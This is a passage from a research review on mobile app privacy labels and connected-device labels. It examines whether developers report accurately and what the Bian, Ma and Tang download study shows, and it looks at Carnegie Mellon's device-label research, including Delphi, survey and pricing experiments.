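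Over-reporting is another sign of confusion, because declaring too much does not help a developer hide data collection. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (Khedkar, Mondal and Bodden, 2024) examines the labels of 70 Android apps and compares 20 of them with the apps' code. It finds both over-reporting, for example by Instagram, and under-reporting, for example by the messaging app Signal. It attributes the errors to Google's abstract definition of collected data and a lack of good tools. But the paper uses a broader definition than Google's, which includes data that an app obtains through its screens, system functions or permissions, even if the data never leaves the phone. Some of the under-reporting it finds may therefore comply with Google's rules.

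Some labels look odd even when read on their own. Khatun and Bello (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, examined 3,111 Android apps that had no usable link to a privacy policy. About 24% declared that they shared data but collected none. Khatun and Bello call this logically inconsistent, although Google's rules allow it in one case, when an app passes data to another app on the same phone without sending it anywhere else. That exception is unlikely to explain nearly a quarter of the sample. Confusion about the form is a better explanation, because a developer trying to conceal sharing would be unlikely to declare it.

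Deliberate concealment is harder to prove because an omission looks the same whatever the motive. In the most suspicious example, which involves privacy policies rather than labels, Silva and colleagues found a developer whose games had separate policy links that all led to the same policy, which was in another company's name. They suggest this may be a tactic to evade automated checks, but they could not confirm how the two companies were connected. Intent affects both who should be punished and which remedies will work. Better forms and tools would reduce honest mistakes, but only outside checks can expose a developer who knows the label is false.

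### Labels compared with privacy policies

The largest studies of accuracy compare two documents that the developer supplies, the label and the privacy policy. In the most recent, from July 2026, Khatun and Bello examined 6,051 Android apps using listings gathered in August and September 2025. They used a language model to identify from each policy which of Google's 14 data categories the app collected and which it shared, giving 28 yes-or-no answers per app to compare with the label.

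The label and policy differed on 33.1% of the answers about collection and 31.1% of those about sharing. The policy mentioned data that the label left out in 23.7% of answers about collection and 26.0% of those about sharing, while the label included data that the policy left out in 9.5% and 5.0%. The largest gap was for personal information such as names and email addresses. For 69.6% of apps, the policy described sharing it but the label did not.

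Some of the agreement on two-thirds of the answers would also be expected by chance, because most apps do not collect or share most kinds of data, so two unrelated documents would often agree on "no". Khatun and Bello corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.31 for collection and 0.16 for sharing.

More than 90% of the apps had at least one item that appeared in the policy but not on the label. However, an app counts toward this figure if just one of 14 categories is mismatched. If 10% of label categories were wrong at random, about 77% of apps would have at least one error. The language model's mistakes also affect the figure. When the researchers checked its answers for 100 apps, a human reader judged that about 9% of the categories it had marked as collected were not in the policy. With seven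 such categories in a typical policy, that would create about 0.6 false entries per app. The proportion of individual answers that disagree is therefore a better guide to accuracy than the proportion of apps with any mismatch.

Silva and colleagues used a similar method on popular apps. They collected 7,770 games, many of which shared a policy, and compared each of the 3,400 distinct policies with the label of the most downloaded game it covered. About 53% of the policies disagreed with the label on at least one item. For another 1,254 policies covering 1,711 other apps, the figure was 61%. Both rates are lower than Khatun and Bello's, but the studies used different samples, categories and language models, so the difference does not show that popular apps have better labels.

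A label can differ from an app's privacy policy and still be accurate. Google gives the example of a weather app that sends the phone's location to a server, fetches the forecast and keeps nothing. Its policy can truthfully mention the use of location while its label, following Google's rules, does not list it. Lawyers also tend to write policies broadly, to cover what a company might do later. One policy may cover a website and dozens of apps, while each label describes a single app. Silva and colleagues found one policy that covered 67 games. When they pooled the labels of all the games under each shared policy, the labels covered more of what the policies mentioned, by about nine percentage points for collection and seven for sharing, but many policies still listed data that none of the labels did.

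A match between the two documents also does not prove that the label is true, since a developer who has forgotten about an advertising library may omit it from both. These studies measure whether developers contradict themselves, which matters to anyone who relies on either document, but researchers have to examine the app to find out whether its label is accurate.

### Labels compared with what apps do

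Researchers can inspect an app's code without running it (static analysis), or run the app and record what it does (dynamic analysis). Static analysis covers code that a short test might never reach, but shows only what the app could do. Dynamic analysis can record data leaving the phone, which is much stronger evidence, but misses anything that does not happen during the test.

Silva and colleagues used static analysis to search about 5,000 games for permissions and system functions that give access to sensitive data, such as location or financial information. The games' privacy policies disclosed 66.8% of these possible uses, while their labels disclosed only 36.4%. The analysis found that 98.3% of the games could access location, a rate so high that it probably includes a good deal of code that never runs or that uses location only on the phone. Google does not require developers to declare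 a permission that the app never uses to collect data. The figures are useful for choosing which apps to investigate, but they don't measure how many labels are false.

Three earlier studies came closer to observing what apps do. They are *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (2024) by Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues; *Lalaine* (2023) by Xiao, Li and colleagues; and *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022) by Koch, Wessels and colleagues.

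| Study | Store | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkalakis and colleagues | Google | Ran nearly 5,000 apps over time | 81% misrepresented their data practices |
| Xiao and colleagues | Apple | Inspected code and ran apps, 5,102 labels in all | 67% of labels did not match the app's behaviour |
| Koch and colleagues | Apple | Recorded network traffic from 1,687 apps | 16% sent data that their labels did not declare |

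The two results for Apple are far apart, but they measure different things. Koch's team counted apps that transmitted undeclared data during a test. The 16% is best read as a minimum, because an app might send other data when people use it for longer or in other ways. Xiao's team combined two methods and also checked whether labels disclosed every purpose, so an app could fail if its label declared the right data but left out a purpose. The lower figure is more relevant to a shopper worried mainly about undeclared collection, and the higher one to a shopper who wants to know how companies use the data. Even the minimum is serious for a label meant for comparing products, because an app that leaves data off its label looks better than an honest competitor.

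None of these methods can show what happens to data after it leaves the phone. Li and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot determine this without access to the systems that receive the data. For example, network traffic can show that an app sent a device identifier to an analytics company, but not whether the company deleted it, kept it for the developer or added it to an advertising profile.

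### Data that is sent but not "shared"

This limitation matters most for Google's service-provider exemption. Google defines a service provider as an entity that processes data on the developer's behalf and according to the developer's instructions. A company that stores the app's data normally qualifies, as does one that analyses app usage solely for the developer. A company that combines data from many developers' apps to build advertising profiles does not qualify, so the developer must declare the data sent to it as shared.

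The exemption is defensible because nearly every app with online features rents servers from another company. If this counted as sharing, most labels would report sharing, and people could not tell an app that stores its files with a hosting company from one that sells its users' locations. Data that goes to a service provider should still appear in the "collected" group, which the exemption does not affect.

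An app labeled "No data shared with third parties" can still send data to other companies, which most people would not expect. Khatun and Bello use the video app MX Player as an example. Its policy describes connections to services such as Google Analytics and Facebook's advertising network, which collect information about installed apps and support advertising based on people's interests. If the developer classifies all these partners as service providers, the label can still state that the app shares no data. Google's rules do not allow this for partners that build profiles across apps, but users and researchers cannot check which partners do so, because that depends on contracts and internal practices they cannot inspect.

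The exemption may also help explain why Khatun and Bello found less agreement about sharing than about collection after correcting for chance. A policy may describe analytics companies as third parties while the label treats them as service providers. Both statements could be true by their own definitions, but a reader of the label would not learn that another company has the data.

Apple's rules avoid this gap by requiring developers to declare the data their partners collect as well as the data they collect themselves. But Apple's label does not distinguish between the two unless the data is used for tracking, and neither store's label names the companies that receive data. This is one reason the labels answered only a minority of people's questions in a separate study, *Do Privacy Labels Answer Users' Privacy Questions?* (Zhang and Sadeh, 2023). Khatun and Bello recommend that Google require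 developers to name their analytics and advertising partners, including those that count as service providers, and to state whether those partners reuse data across apps. This list would fit in the second layer of the label, where journalists and researchers could use it.

### What the stores check

Google tells developers that its review is "not designed to verify the accuracy and completeness" of their declarations. If Google notices discrepancies, it can require corrections, block updates or remove the app. Its User Data policy also forbids misleading information about data practices. Google says it does not verify more because only the developer has all the necessary information. This is true of what happens on the developer's servers, but outsiders can record the data an app sends from the phone, as university researchers have done for thousands of apps.

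Apple describes its labels as "self-reported by the developer". In its guide for developers, Apple holds developers responsible for keeping their answers accurate and describes no check of those answers against what the app does. Apple has tried to prevent mistakes by making its instructions clearer. It expanded its rules on data such as emails, text messages and gameplay content, according to MacRumors' *Apple Offers Developers Clarification on Some App Privacy Data Reporting Requirements* (2021). Developers can change their answers at any time without submitting a new version of the app, which makes corrections easy but also allows a label to change when the software has not.

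Apple has since added "privacy manifests", files in which the makers of third-party libraries describe what their software collects, using the same terms as the label. Manifests address one of the most common honest mistakes, since developers no longer have to work out for themselves what a library does. But like the labels, manifests are self-reported, so an error in one can spread to every app that relies on it.

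Users do not always know who wrote a label. Eight of the 24 people whom Lin and colleagues interviewed thought that Apple or Google had. Most of the 24 doubted that the labels were completely accurate. Lin and colleagues recommend that each label state who wrote it and whether anyone has verified it, and that the app stores check labels automatically whenever a developer updates an app.

Some of these checks would be simple. In a larger set of labels that Koch's team examined, 13% listed personal information as "not linked to you", which contradicts Apple's definition, so the form could flag the problem. Khatun and Bello propose that Google also compare each label with the app's policy and show users a consistency score. This would expose many contradictions, but developers could raise their score by leaving out of the policy whatever the label omits. Testing the app's traffic would be harder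 to evade, because developers would have to change what the app sends or declare it.

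## Whether Apple's labels reduced app downloads

*The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* (Bian, Ma and Tang, 2023), the largest study of the market effect of Apple's privacy labels, estimates that an average iPhone app lost 14% of its weekly downloads and 15% of its revenue once its label appeared, relative to the Android version of the same app. If the estimate is right, privacy labels work far better than interviews with iPhone users suggest, since most of those interviewed did not know the labels existed.

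### The same app in two stores

The three economists began with the 10,000 apps most downloaded in the United States in 2020, which accounted for more than 80% of all downloads. They kept the 7,692 with both iPhone and Android versions. Their weekly figures cover January 2020 to August 2021 and come from Sensor Tower, an analytics company that estimates downloads and revenue (subscriptions and in-app purchases) from app rankings and data supplied by partner apps.

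Apple's labels arrived gradually. From 14 December 2020, developers had to fill one in when they next submitted a new version of their app. In the first two weeks, 300 to 500 apps a day gained a label, and others followed throughout the first half of 2021. Google did not introduce its own labels until 2022, so the Android versions had none during the study.

Suppose an app's iPhone version falls from 10,000 downloads a week to 9,460 after its label appears. Many things could have caused that 5.4% drop. Over the same weeks, the Android version rises from 10,000 to 11,000. If the iPhone version would otherwise have grown at the same rate, it would also have reached 11,000, so its downloads are 1,540, or 14%, lower than expected. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, because it compares the change in one group with the change in another. It removes the effect of anything that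 changes downloads of both versions equally, such as a lockdown or a popular new feature, but the estimate still includes the effect of anything besides the label that affected only one of the two stores.

The 14% is therefore a gap between an app's iPhone and Android versions and need not mean that iPhone downloads fell. The regression results imply that after an app's label appeared, its Android version did about 22% better than the model otherwise predicts, and its iPhone version about 7% better. Developers may release updates when they are putting effort into an app, which would help both versions. The gap could come from something that held back the iPhone version or helped the Android one. It is 13% when the logarithms are converted exactly instead of being read as percentages, and the margin of error is wide, from roughly 6% to 20%.

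### Which apps lost the most

If people were reading the labels, apps that collect more data should have suffered more, and they did.

| Apps | Downloads | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All apps with labels | −14% | −15% |
| Apps that track users | −17% | −20% |
| Apps that do not | −6% (could be chance) | −9% |
| Top tenth of their category by market share | −8% | −14% |
| The other nine-tenths | −14% | −15% |

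*Change in the iPhone version relative to the Android version, calculated from the results of Bian and colleagues.*

The loss of revenue was 2.2 times as large for apps that track users as for apps that do not. Bian and colleagues found no detectable fall in downloads among the quarter of apps that declared the fewest types of data. Downloads fell further for apps that declared more data for advertising, analytics or personalisation, but did not fall reliably further for apps that declared more data for making the app work.

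Popular and long-established apps lost fewer downloads, which the paper attributes to a lack of good substitutes. That explanation fits Kelley's finding that privacy information matters most when the options are similar.

Results from other countries are less consistent. Among each country's most popular apps, the quarter that collected the most data lost about 20% of downloads in the United States and Canada and 12% in Britain, with no clear effect in Germany, France, Italy, South Korea or Russia. But when the same 1,284 apps were compared across all ten countries in the study, the response was strongest in France. The differences between countries are therefore weak evidence about national attitudes.

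The study also covers publicly traded companies. Over the six months after a company's labels appeared, its shares trailed the predictions of standard models by 6.5% to 11%, depending on the model. Companies whose apps collected more types of data than the median trailed by 10% to 15%, and the rest by 3% to 8%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on downloads, which can be compared with downloads of the same app on Android. Share prices have no such comparison, so the result could partly reflect other things that hurt companies with apps in early 2021.

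In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *How Data Privacy Concerns Impact Firm Performance*, Tang used the findings to explain the "privacy paradox", in which people say they care about privacy but give their data away. In her view there is no paradox, because people did not know what apps collected, and they acted on this information once they could easily find it.

### Apple's tracking rule

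On 26 April 2021, about four months before the data end, Apple made a second change, App Tracking Transparency, which requires iPhone apps to show a pop-up asking permission before they track someone across other companies' apps and websites. If the person refuses, the app cannot read the phone's advertising identifier, a code advertisers use to recognise the same device in different apps. Most people refused, and *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (2023) puts the share of trackable users after such privacy changes at 17% on Apple devices and 91% on Android.

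This could have reduced iPhone downloads even if nobody read a label. Many developers find users through app-install ads, which, as *Advertising Spillovers in Mobile Apps* (2025) explains, generally link straight to an app's store page. Without the identifier, advertisers have more trouble choosing who sees an ad and telling which ads led to downloads. An app that depended on such ads would gain fewer new users on iPhones, while its Android version would be unaffected or would receive the money no longer spent on iPhone ads.

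The rule greatly disrupted advertising. Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, found that online sellers that had relied heavily on Meta's advertising lost between 8% and 40% of their revenue after the rule, relative to sellers that had relied on it less. The app market as a whole held up better, and Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, found that developers adapted rather than leaving. However, the iPhone versions of many apps could still have fallen behind their Android versions.

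The rule would also explain much of the pattern in the table. Apps that buy targeted ads are likely to exchange data with advertising networks, so they are likely to have a tracking group on their label. Famous apps depend less on ads to be found. We therefore cannot tell whether intrusive and replaceable apps lost the most downloads because people avoided what they read on the labels or because they no longer saw the ads.

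When the economist Ginger Jin, who had earlier studied restaurant grades in Los Angeles, discussed the paper at a seminar, she asked how much of the labels' apparent effect came from the tracking rule (Jin, 2023). She pointed out that share prices responded slowly to the labels but immediately to the rule. According to the paper, a company's shares began to slip about 40 days after its labels appeared, but they lost 2% to 3% in the 30 days after the rule took effect. Bian and colleagues argue that the pop-up drew attention to practices that the labels had already disclosed. A simpler reading is that investors expected the rule to cost these companies advertising revenue.

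### How well the authors' checks answer the objection

Bian and colleagues ran many checks that deal well with some other explanations. They pretended that the labels had arrived one or two years earlier and found no effect. They also pretended that each app's first new version after 14 December 2019 had introduced its label, and again found no effect, so neither the Christmas season nor the release of a new version explains the gap. Leaving out the holiday weeks or the apps that were late with their labels made little difference to the results.

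These checks do not remove the effect of the tracking rule. The model accounts for steady trends in each store and for weekly shocks common to both, but not for a sudden change in April that affected only iPhones. About half of the weeks of data after the first labels come after the rule. Every reported estimate of the labels' average effect on downloads includes those later weeks, and the paper discusses the rule mainly in an appendix on investors.

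The best evidence that the labels reduced downloads is the timing of the first losses. Among apps that track users, downloads of the iPhone versions kept pace with those of the Android versions until the week the label appeared, then began to fall behind. Most apps received their labels in December or January, so the gap opened months before the tracking rule took effect in April. It kept widening through the end of the data. The paper's explanation is that people were gradually becoming aware of the labels, but the gap should also widen if more of the later weeks fall under the rule. The labels therefore plausibly reduced downloads before April, probably by less than 14%.

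In separate work in progress, Ma, one of the three authors, finds that apps that track users had significant declines in downloads and revenue after the tracking rule. Unless the effects of the labels and the rule can be separated, both studies may include some of the same losses.

Another assumption is that developers kept collecting the same data and only buyers' knowledge changed. In support of this, Bian and colleagues show that between 1% and 2.6% of apps altered their labels in any quarter. Jin used this finding to raise an objection, asking why so few developers cut back if intrusive apps were losing so many customers. Changing a business model may be too expensive, but developers may also have seen little sign that the labels were driving customers away. Apps were more likely to add data to their labels than to remove it, with 0.57% adding some in an average month and 0.21% removing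 some.

An unchanged label is also weak evidence that an app's behaviour hasn't changed, because many labels are inaccurate. Reinhold Kesler compared Apple's store with Google's before and after the tracking rule. According to PPC Land's *Apple ATT shifted 0.07% of apps to paid downloads, four-year study finds*, he found that developers did change the data they collect.

### App rankings as a second test

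Garg and Telang (2022), in *Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand*, followed the top 100 iPhone apps in each of 22 categories from November 2020 to June 2021. They compared each app's rank in the 30 days before its label appeared with its rank in the 30 days after, without download figures or an Android comparison. For most apps, that period would have ended before the tracking rule began.

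The estimated effect was far smaller. A free app's rank in its category worsened by 0.49% if its label listed data used for tracking, by 0.52% if it listed data linked to the user and by 0.46% if it listed data not linked to the user. For an app in 50th place, each of these is a drop of about a quarter of a place. Paid apps showed no reliable change. The similarity of the three figures casts some doubt on whether people were reading the labels, because data used for tracking should worry readers more than data not linked to them.

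However, rankings can fail to show a general decline. If every app in a category lost 14% of its downloads, the order would stay the same, and hundreds of apps were gaining labels in the same weeks. Apps that dropped out of the top 100 also disappear from the data. Rankings should still show people moving from intrusive apps to less intrusive ones, but Garg and Telang found little such movement. They also concluded that developers chose strategically when to add their labels. This complicates both studies because an app's label date may coincide with other plans for the app.

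### How a label that few people read could matter

In the interviews by Lin and colleagues, two of 12 iPhone users named the labels as a place to learn about an app's data. If the same share of all iPhone users looked at the labels, more than 80% of those who looked would have to abandon a download to produce a 14% fall in downloads. This is harder to believe because the label is below the ratings and reviews. People have to scroll down to find it, and someone who has already decided to download the app can do so without scrolling.

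Switching between apps does not easily explain the result either, because a download lost by one app is gained by another and the sample covers most of the market. Switching could produce an average loss if people left many small apps for a few large ones. Otherwise, iPhone users must have downloaded fewer apps overall than would be expected from the Android figures. But Bian and colleagues write that total downloads in the two stores followed a "strikingly similar trajectory" through July 2021, more than seven months after the first labels appeared.

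Publicity might have made iPhone owners wary of apps that collect a lot of data, even if they never saw a label. Apple announced the labels in June 2020, and *Uncovering Relationships between Android Developers, User Privacy, and Developer Willingness to Reduce Fingerprinting Risks* (2026) notes that Apple has marketed itself as the more private platform and that its tracking rule was widely publicised. If publicity reduced downloads, the losses should follow the news rather than each app's own label. When Bian and colleagues used 14 December 2020 as the starting date for every app, their estimate hardly changed, which fits this explanation. This is weak evidence, though, because so many labels appeared soon after that date.

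Developers' decisions may account for another part of the gap. Jin asked whether developers had given priority to Android users, which would widen the gap even if the labels put off no iPhone owners. In work on the tracking rule, Ma found that developers adjusted their apps' advertising and raised the prices of in-app purchases. Higher prices could affect both revenue and demand for the app. These responses are not evidence that a label helped anyone choose an app.

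The estimate has not changed much since 2023. The conference version, *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* (Bian, Ma and Tang, 2024), repeats the 14% and 15% figures, although its summary no longer mentions share prices. The paper has not yet appeared in a journal. Ma lists it as "Reject & Resubmit" at the *Journal of Political Economy*, meaning the editors rejected it but would consider a new version. Ma's later summary, *US Centre Summer Research Grant Report*, adds that people would pay about $7 a year to avoid an average app's data collection.

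*The Demand for Data Privacy* (Bian, Ma and Tang, 2025), by the same three economists, describes a planned experiment that could separate the effects of the two Apple policies. Participants would see a fictitious app with either a long privacy policy, a privacy label or a tracking pop-up, and say whether they would download it. The plan calls for five waves of 600 people, but the public registration contains no results. The survey could compare reactions to a label and a pop-up, but it could not show how many shoppers would scroll down to a label, because participants are shown it directly. Rerunning the original download study with data that stop on 25 April 2021 would test the 14% figure more directly.

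## The Carnegie Mellon label for connected devices

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed a label for connected devices and tested it in controlled studies published from 2019 to 2023. The weakness of this evidence is that the devices on sale at the time did not carry the label. The evidence on Apple's labels does come from a live market, but one in which too much changed at once. Pardis Emami-Naeini led the Carnegie Mellon work. Her co-authors included Lorrie Cranor, who had helped to design the privacy grid and the app store checklist.

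A device label has to cover security as well as privacy. A thermostat can stay on a wall for decades, and it becomes easier to attack once its maker stops sending security updates. Insecure default passwords also make devices easier to attack, and they helped criminals take over hundreds of thousands of connected devices in the Mirai attack of 2016.

### What buyers considered, before and after

The team first interviewed 24 people who had already bought devices such as smart speakers, cameras and activity trackers (Emami-Naeini, Dixon and colleagues, 2019, *Exploring How Privacy and Security Factor into IoT Device Purchase Behavior*). The interviewers did not mention privacy or security until each person had explained why they bought the device and what had bothered them since.

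Only eight of the 24 buyers had considered privacy or security while comparing products. Eleven began to worry after the purchase, usually because of a news report, a friend's remark or something unexpected the device did. Five were never concerned. Worrying after the purchase is often too late to do much good. One woman had put a sticker over her laptop's camera but could not do the same to her home security camera, because it had to stay uncovered to work.

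Near the end of the interviews, participants sorted cards by how much each factor influenced their purchases. Privacy and security ranked just behind features and price, and ahead of factors such as brand and customer reviews. But the researchers gave everyone cards for privacy and security, including people who had never raised them, and the sorting followed a long discussion of both. Since two-thirds of the participants had ignored privacy and security when they bought their devices, the ranking probably reflects what they thought should matter once reminded.

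Almost all the interviewees said they would pay 10% to 30% more for a device that came with privacy and security information. This premium was for having the information, regardless of its content. Those unwilling to pay it often said they would not believe the manufacturer.

The interviewees also compared three rough labels for an invented camera, thermostat or toothbrush, one describing good practices, one poor and one mixed. Almost everyone looked first at the star ratings, which came from independent organisations, and used them to pick out the most protective device. In the security section they looked largely for convenience, preferring automatic updates and fingerprint locks because these saved effort.

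In a follow-up survey, 200 people rated how much influence various factors would have on their choice of three devices, from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). Security averaged 4.0 for a camera, 3.5 for a thermostat and 2.5 for a toothbrush, and privacy scored nearly the same. The researchers included 14 other factors to disguise the survey's purpose and did not analyse those answers, so the results cannot confirm that privacy ranks just behind features and price.

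### Twenty-two experts and 47 items

Emami-Naeini and colleagues used the Delphi method to decide what the label should contain. Dalkey and Helmer developed this method in the 1950s to find agreement among experts without a meeting. Experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and answer again. The anonymity gives famous or forceful members less influence over the others.

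The 22 experts came from companies, universities, government and campaign groups. In the first round, each gave an hour-long interview about what belonged on a label, and together they named 47 items. In the second round, 17 of them gave reasons for or against including particular items. In the third, 21 of them read the main arguments on each side, then judged whether an item belonged on the label and, if so, whether it should go on the package or in an online layer behind a QR code.

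Majorities kept 30 items and rejected 17. They assigned 12 to the package, including the end date for security updates, the types of data and sensors, and any default password. They assigned 13 to the online layer, including how long the company keeps data, what it could infer from the data, and whether the device works without the internet. They disagreed about where to put most of the other items they kept.

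These majorities were small. To avoid tiring the experts, the researchers showed each of them only a third of the items, so about seven experts judged each item and four votes could decide it. The experts also never saw the finished label. The researchers treated the votes as advice and overruled several, sometimes after interviews with 15 people who had bought connected devices.

| Item | What most experts wanted | Final decision | Main reason |
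|---|---|---|---|
| Independent privacy and security ratings | Package | Left off for the time being | Nobody was rating devices on a large scale |
| Warranty period | Package | Left off | Little to do with privacy or security |
| How often the device shares data | Package | Online | Few people understand why it matters |
| Physical actions, such as talking or blinking | Package | Online | Consumers saw it as a safety matter |
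| Purpose of collecting data | Online | Package | Earlier research found that it strongly affects privacy decisions |
| Where the company stores data | Online | Package | Storage on the device and in the cloud carry different risks |
| Who receives or buys the data | No agreement on the layer | Package | All 15 consumers were concerned about it |
| How the company handles reports of security flaws | Left off | Online | 13 of 15 consumers took it as a sign of good practice |
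| Software and hardware components | Left off | Online | Useful to outside specialists |
| Compatible products, such as Alexa | Left off | Online | Consumers asked for links to those products' privacy policies |

*Items on which the researchers departed from the experts' preferences or settled a disagreement, from the study by Emami-Naeini and colleagues.*

The experts and consumers differed most clearly over where to disclose who receives the data. Some experts wanted this information online because a company can change its partners after printing the box. The researchers first tried that, but eight of the 15 consumers said data sharing or selling was among the most important facts for their decision. A printed list of recipients could still be out of date by the time somebody buys the device.

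The lack of ratings may matter more than anything the researchers moved. The experts wanted ratings on the package, all 15 consumers liked the idea, and the people in the 2019 interviews had used them before reading anything else. Without ratings, the label is descriptive and self-declared, like those in the app stores. Some experts had doubts about stars. One predicted that "everybody's gonna figure out how to get the five star", after which the stars would no longer distinguish good devices from bad ones. Another preferred a minimum standard, arguing that people buying a space heater don't need a score, because they just want to know that it won't set the house on fire.

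The package layer of the sample label, made for an invented security camera, gives the end date for automatic updates and explains how users log in. A grid below has one column for video and one for audio. Its rows show why the company collects the data, whether it stores the data on the camera or in the cloud, and who receives or buys it. The online layer adds technical details such as open ports, the points through which other computers can connect to the device. One expert argued that companies should have to list these ports even if buyers do not understand them, because "there would be an incentive to make them few".

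The 15 consumers could explain everything on the package and discuss the risks of all of it except identifiable data. They did not see that as a risk, perhaps because a security camera is more useful if it shows who is at the door. They understood less of the online layer but wanted to keep most of it. One man did not know two of the technical terms and said he would ask about them on Reddit. Eleven liked having two layers, while four objected to scanning a code in a shop. Two suspected that companies would put bad news online, where few people would see it.

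### A label that software can read

The team also built tools for producing and using the label. *An Informative Security and Privacy "Nutrition" Label* (Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, 2022) describes an online form that turns a manufacturer's answers into a label and a file that software can read. With an experimental phone app, shoppers could scan two packages and compare them side by side, or choose practices that should trigger a warning. Such an app could be the kind of intermediary Bar-Gill favours, and it would reduce how much people have to read. But it would repeat any false statement the manufacturer had put in the form.

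While writing definitions for the form, the team reviewed more than 70 standards, guidelines and other documents on connected devices. On average, each security item on the label appeared in 20 of them and each privacy item in only five. Most of the experts had said that security is easier to measure than privacy. A body checking the label would therefore find it easier to verify claims about passwords and updates than claims about what a company does with recordings.

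### Which facts change people's minds

The next study, *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception* (2021), tested the label's contents one at a time. Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues surveyed 1,371 Americans through Mechanical Turk. Participants imagined buying a smart speaker or a smart light bulb, for themselves or as a gift. The device had the features they expected and was within their budget. Its label stated a single fact, such as "sold to: third parties", with a plain-language explanation.

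Each participant judged three facts, drawn at random from 33. For each fact, they said whether it made the device seem more or less risky and whether it made them more or less willing to buy the device. Most of the facts came in pairs, one describing the most protective practice and the other the least protective.

The researchers compared every fact with a label that said the company used the data to make the device work. According to their model, 41% of people would see more risk after reading that label, which is odds of 41 to 59. The odds were 26.6 times as high if the label said that the company sold data to third parties, which means that about 95% of people would see more risk.

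| Fact on the label | Odds of seeing more risk | Odds of being more willing to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Company sells data to third parties | 26.6 times higher | 24.1 times lower |
| No control over who can use the device | 19.1 times higher | 16.3 times lower |
| No security updates | 9.6 times higher | 8.4 times lower |
| Company uses data to make money | 6.1 times higher | 8.9 times lower |
| Company takes one month on average to fix security flaws | 3.1 times higher | 3.0 times lower |
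| Internal and external security audits | 2.7 times lower | 1.6 times higher |
| Automatic security updates | 9.9 times lower | 4.3 times higher |
| Multi-factor authentication | 45.6 times lower | 8.3 times higher |
| Company keeps no data in the cloud | 50.9 times lower | 13.7 times higher |
| Company shares data with nobody | 50.9 times lower | 18.5 times higher |

*Selected results from the survey by Emami-Naeini and colleagues, compared with a label that said the company used data for the device to function.*

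Nearly every fact shifted opinion in the direction the researchers expected, and most affected perceived risk more than willingness to buy. The clearest example is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Of those who saw it, 89% thought it reduced the risk, but many did not want the inconvenience. One man asked what would happen if his wife or a guest wanted to use the speaker. But using data to make money reduced willingness to buy more than it raised perceived risk, so some people may object to this even if they do not expect it to harm them.

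How long a company keeps data had a strong influence, but this information appeared only in the online part of the label, so the researchers recommended moving it to the package.

### Security practices that did not reassure

The main surprise was how people reacted to the average time a company takes to fix security flaws. The researchers had expected one month to reassure people, because guidelines from the testing company Underwriters Laboratories allow a month for the most severe flaws and three months for others. Instead, 78% of those who saw "1 month" thought the device was riskier, as did 91% of those who saw "6 months". Of the 122 people who saw "1 month", 68 did not know whether that was long or short. Most participants wanted a fix within days.

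The researchers concluded that the label should leave this item out. But each person in the survey saw at most one of the two figures, so nobody could compare one month with six. As with Hsee's music dictionaries, a number may mean little until people can compare it with another. One month might look good next to a device whose maker takes six. The survey shows that the figure alarms people who see it by itself, but it didn't test whether the figure helps them choose between devices.

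Other statements had little effect because they were vague. Of the 125 people who read that a device had internal and external security audits, 31 wanted to know who the auditors were and what they could see, and 14 assumed that every product on sale had passed an audit. Distrust also limited the label's effect. Of the 123 people who read that the company used data for the device to function, 53 did not trust the company to use it only for that purpose. They had some reason for doubt, because according to the label's own explanation, the company might also use the data to develop new features.

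Outright misunderstandings of updates were rare. Five of 125 people thought a device without security updates must already be as secure as possible, and eight of 253 thought a device that needed fixes must be insecure. However, the survey placed an explanation beside every fact, so it could not show how people would understand the short phrases on a package.

A later study, *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, 2023), tested the phrases alone by asking 130 people to define terms from the label before reading any explanation. At least 74% of people understood most of the terms, but many misunderstood two of the most important warnings. "No access control" means that anyone can use the device, yet 60% got it wrong, nearly all of them because they thought the manufacturer had no control over it. "Identifiable" cloud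 storage means that the company can link the data to a person. Of those who saw the phrase, 53% got it wrong, and many thought that only they could see the data, after proving their identity.

These mistakes are worse than simple confusion because they make a bad practice seem good. The 15 consumers in the earlier interviews showed no such trouble with the package, but they had a complete label and an hour to discuss it.

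### An experiment with prices

The 2023 study mainly aimed to find out how much people would pay. The researchers wanted participants to believe that real money was at stake, so they presented the study as market research for a retailer. They told participants they could win a discount coupon for "Model X", a forthcoming $60 smart speaker or smoke detector. Model X did not exist, and when the study ended, the researchers explained the deception and paid everyone $10.

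In the first part, each of the 130 participants completed several six-row tables. Every row offered a choice between two versions of Model X that differed in one practice. The less attractive version always came with a $35 coupon. The coupon for the other version started at $35 and fell by $5 a row, down to $10. Suppose someone prefers automatic updates and a $20 coupon to no updates and a $35 coupon, but switches when the smaller coupon drops to $15. Automatic updates are then worth $15 to $20 to that person.

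The researchers promised to pick one row at random and honour the participant's choice in that row. This gave people a reason to answer truthfully, because anyone who exaggerated the value of updates could end up with a smaller coupon than they would have liked. Economists call this method a multiple price list.

| Change in the device | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Cloud data linked to a person → cloud data with identity removed | $13.31 |
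| No access control → password | $12.74 |
| No security updates → automatic updates | $12.26 |
| Data shared with third parties → shared with nobody | $11.80 |
| Manual security updates → automatic updates | $5.75 |
| Password → multi-factor authentication | –$2.63 (could be chance) |
| Cloud data with identity removed → no cloud storage | –$7.54 |

*Selected estimates from the pricing experiment by Emami-Naeini and colleagues. They are relative to a change that participants valued at about nothing, which was to stop using data for personalisation.*

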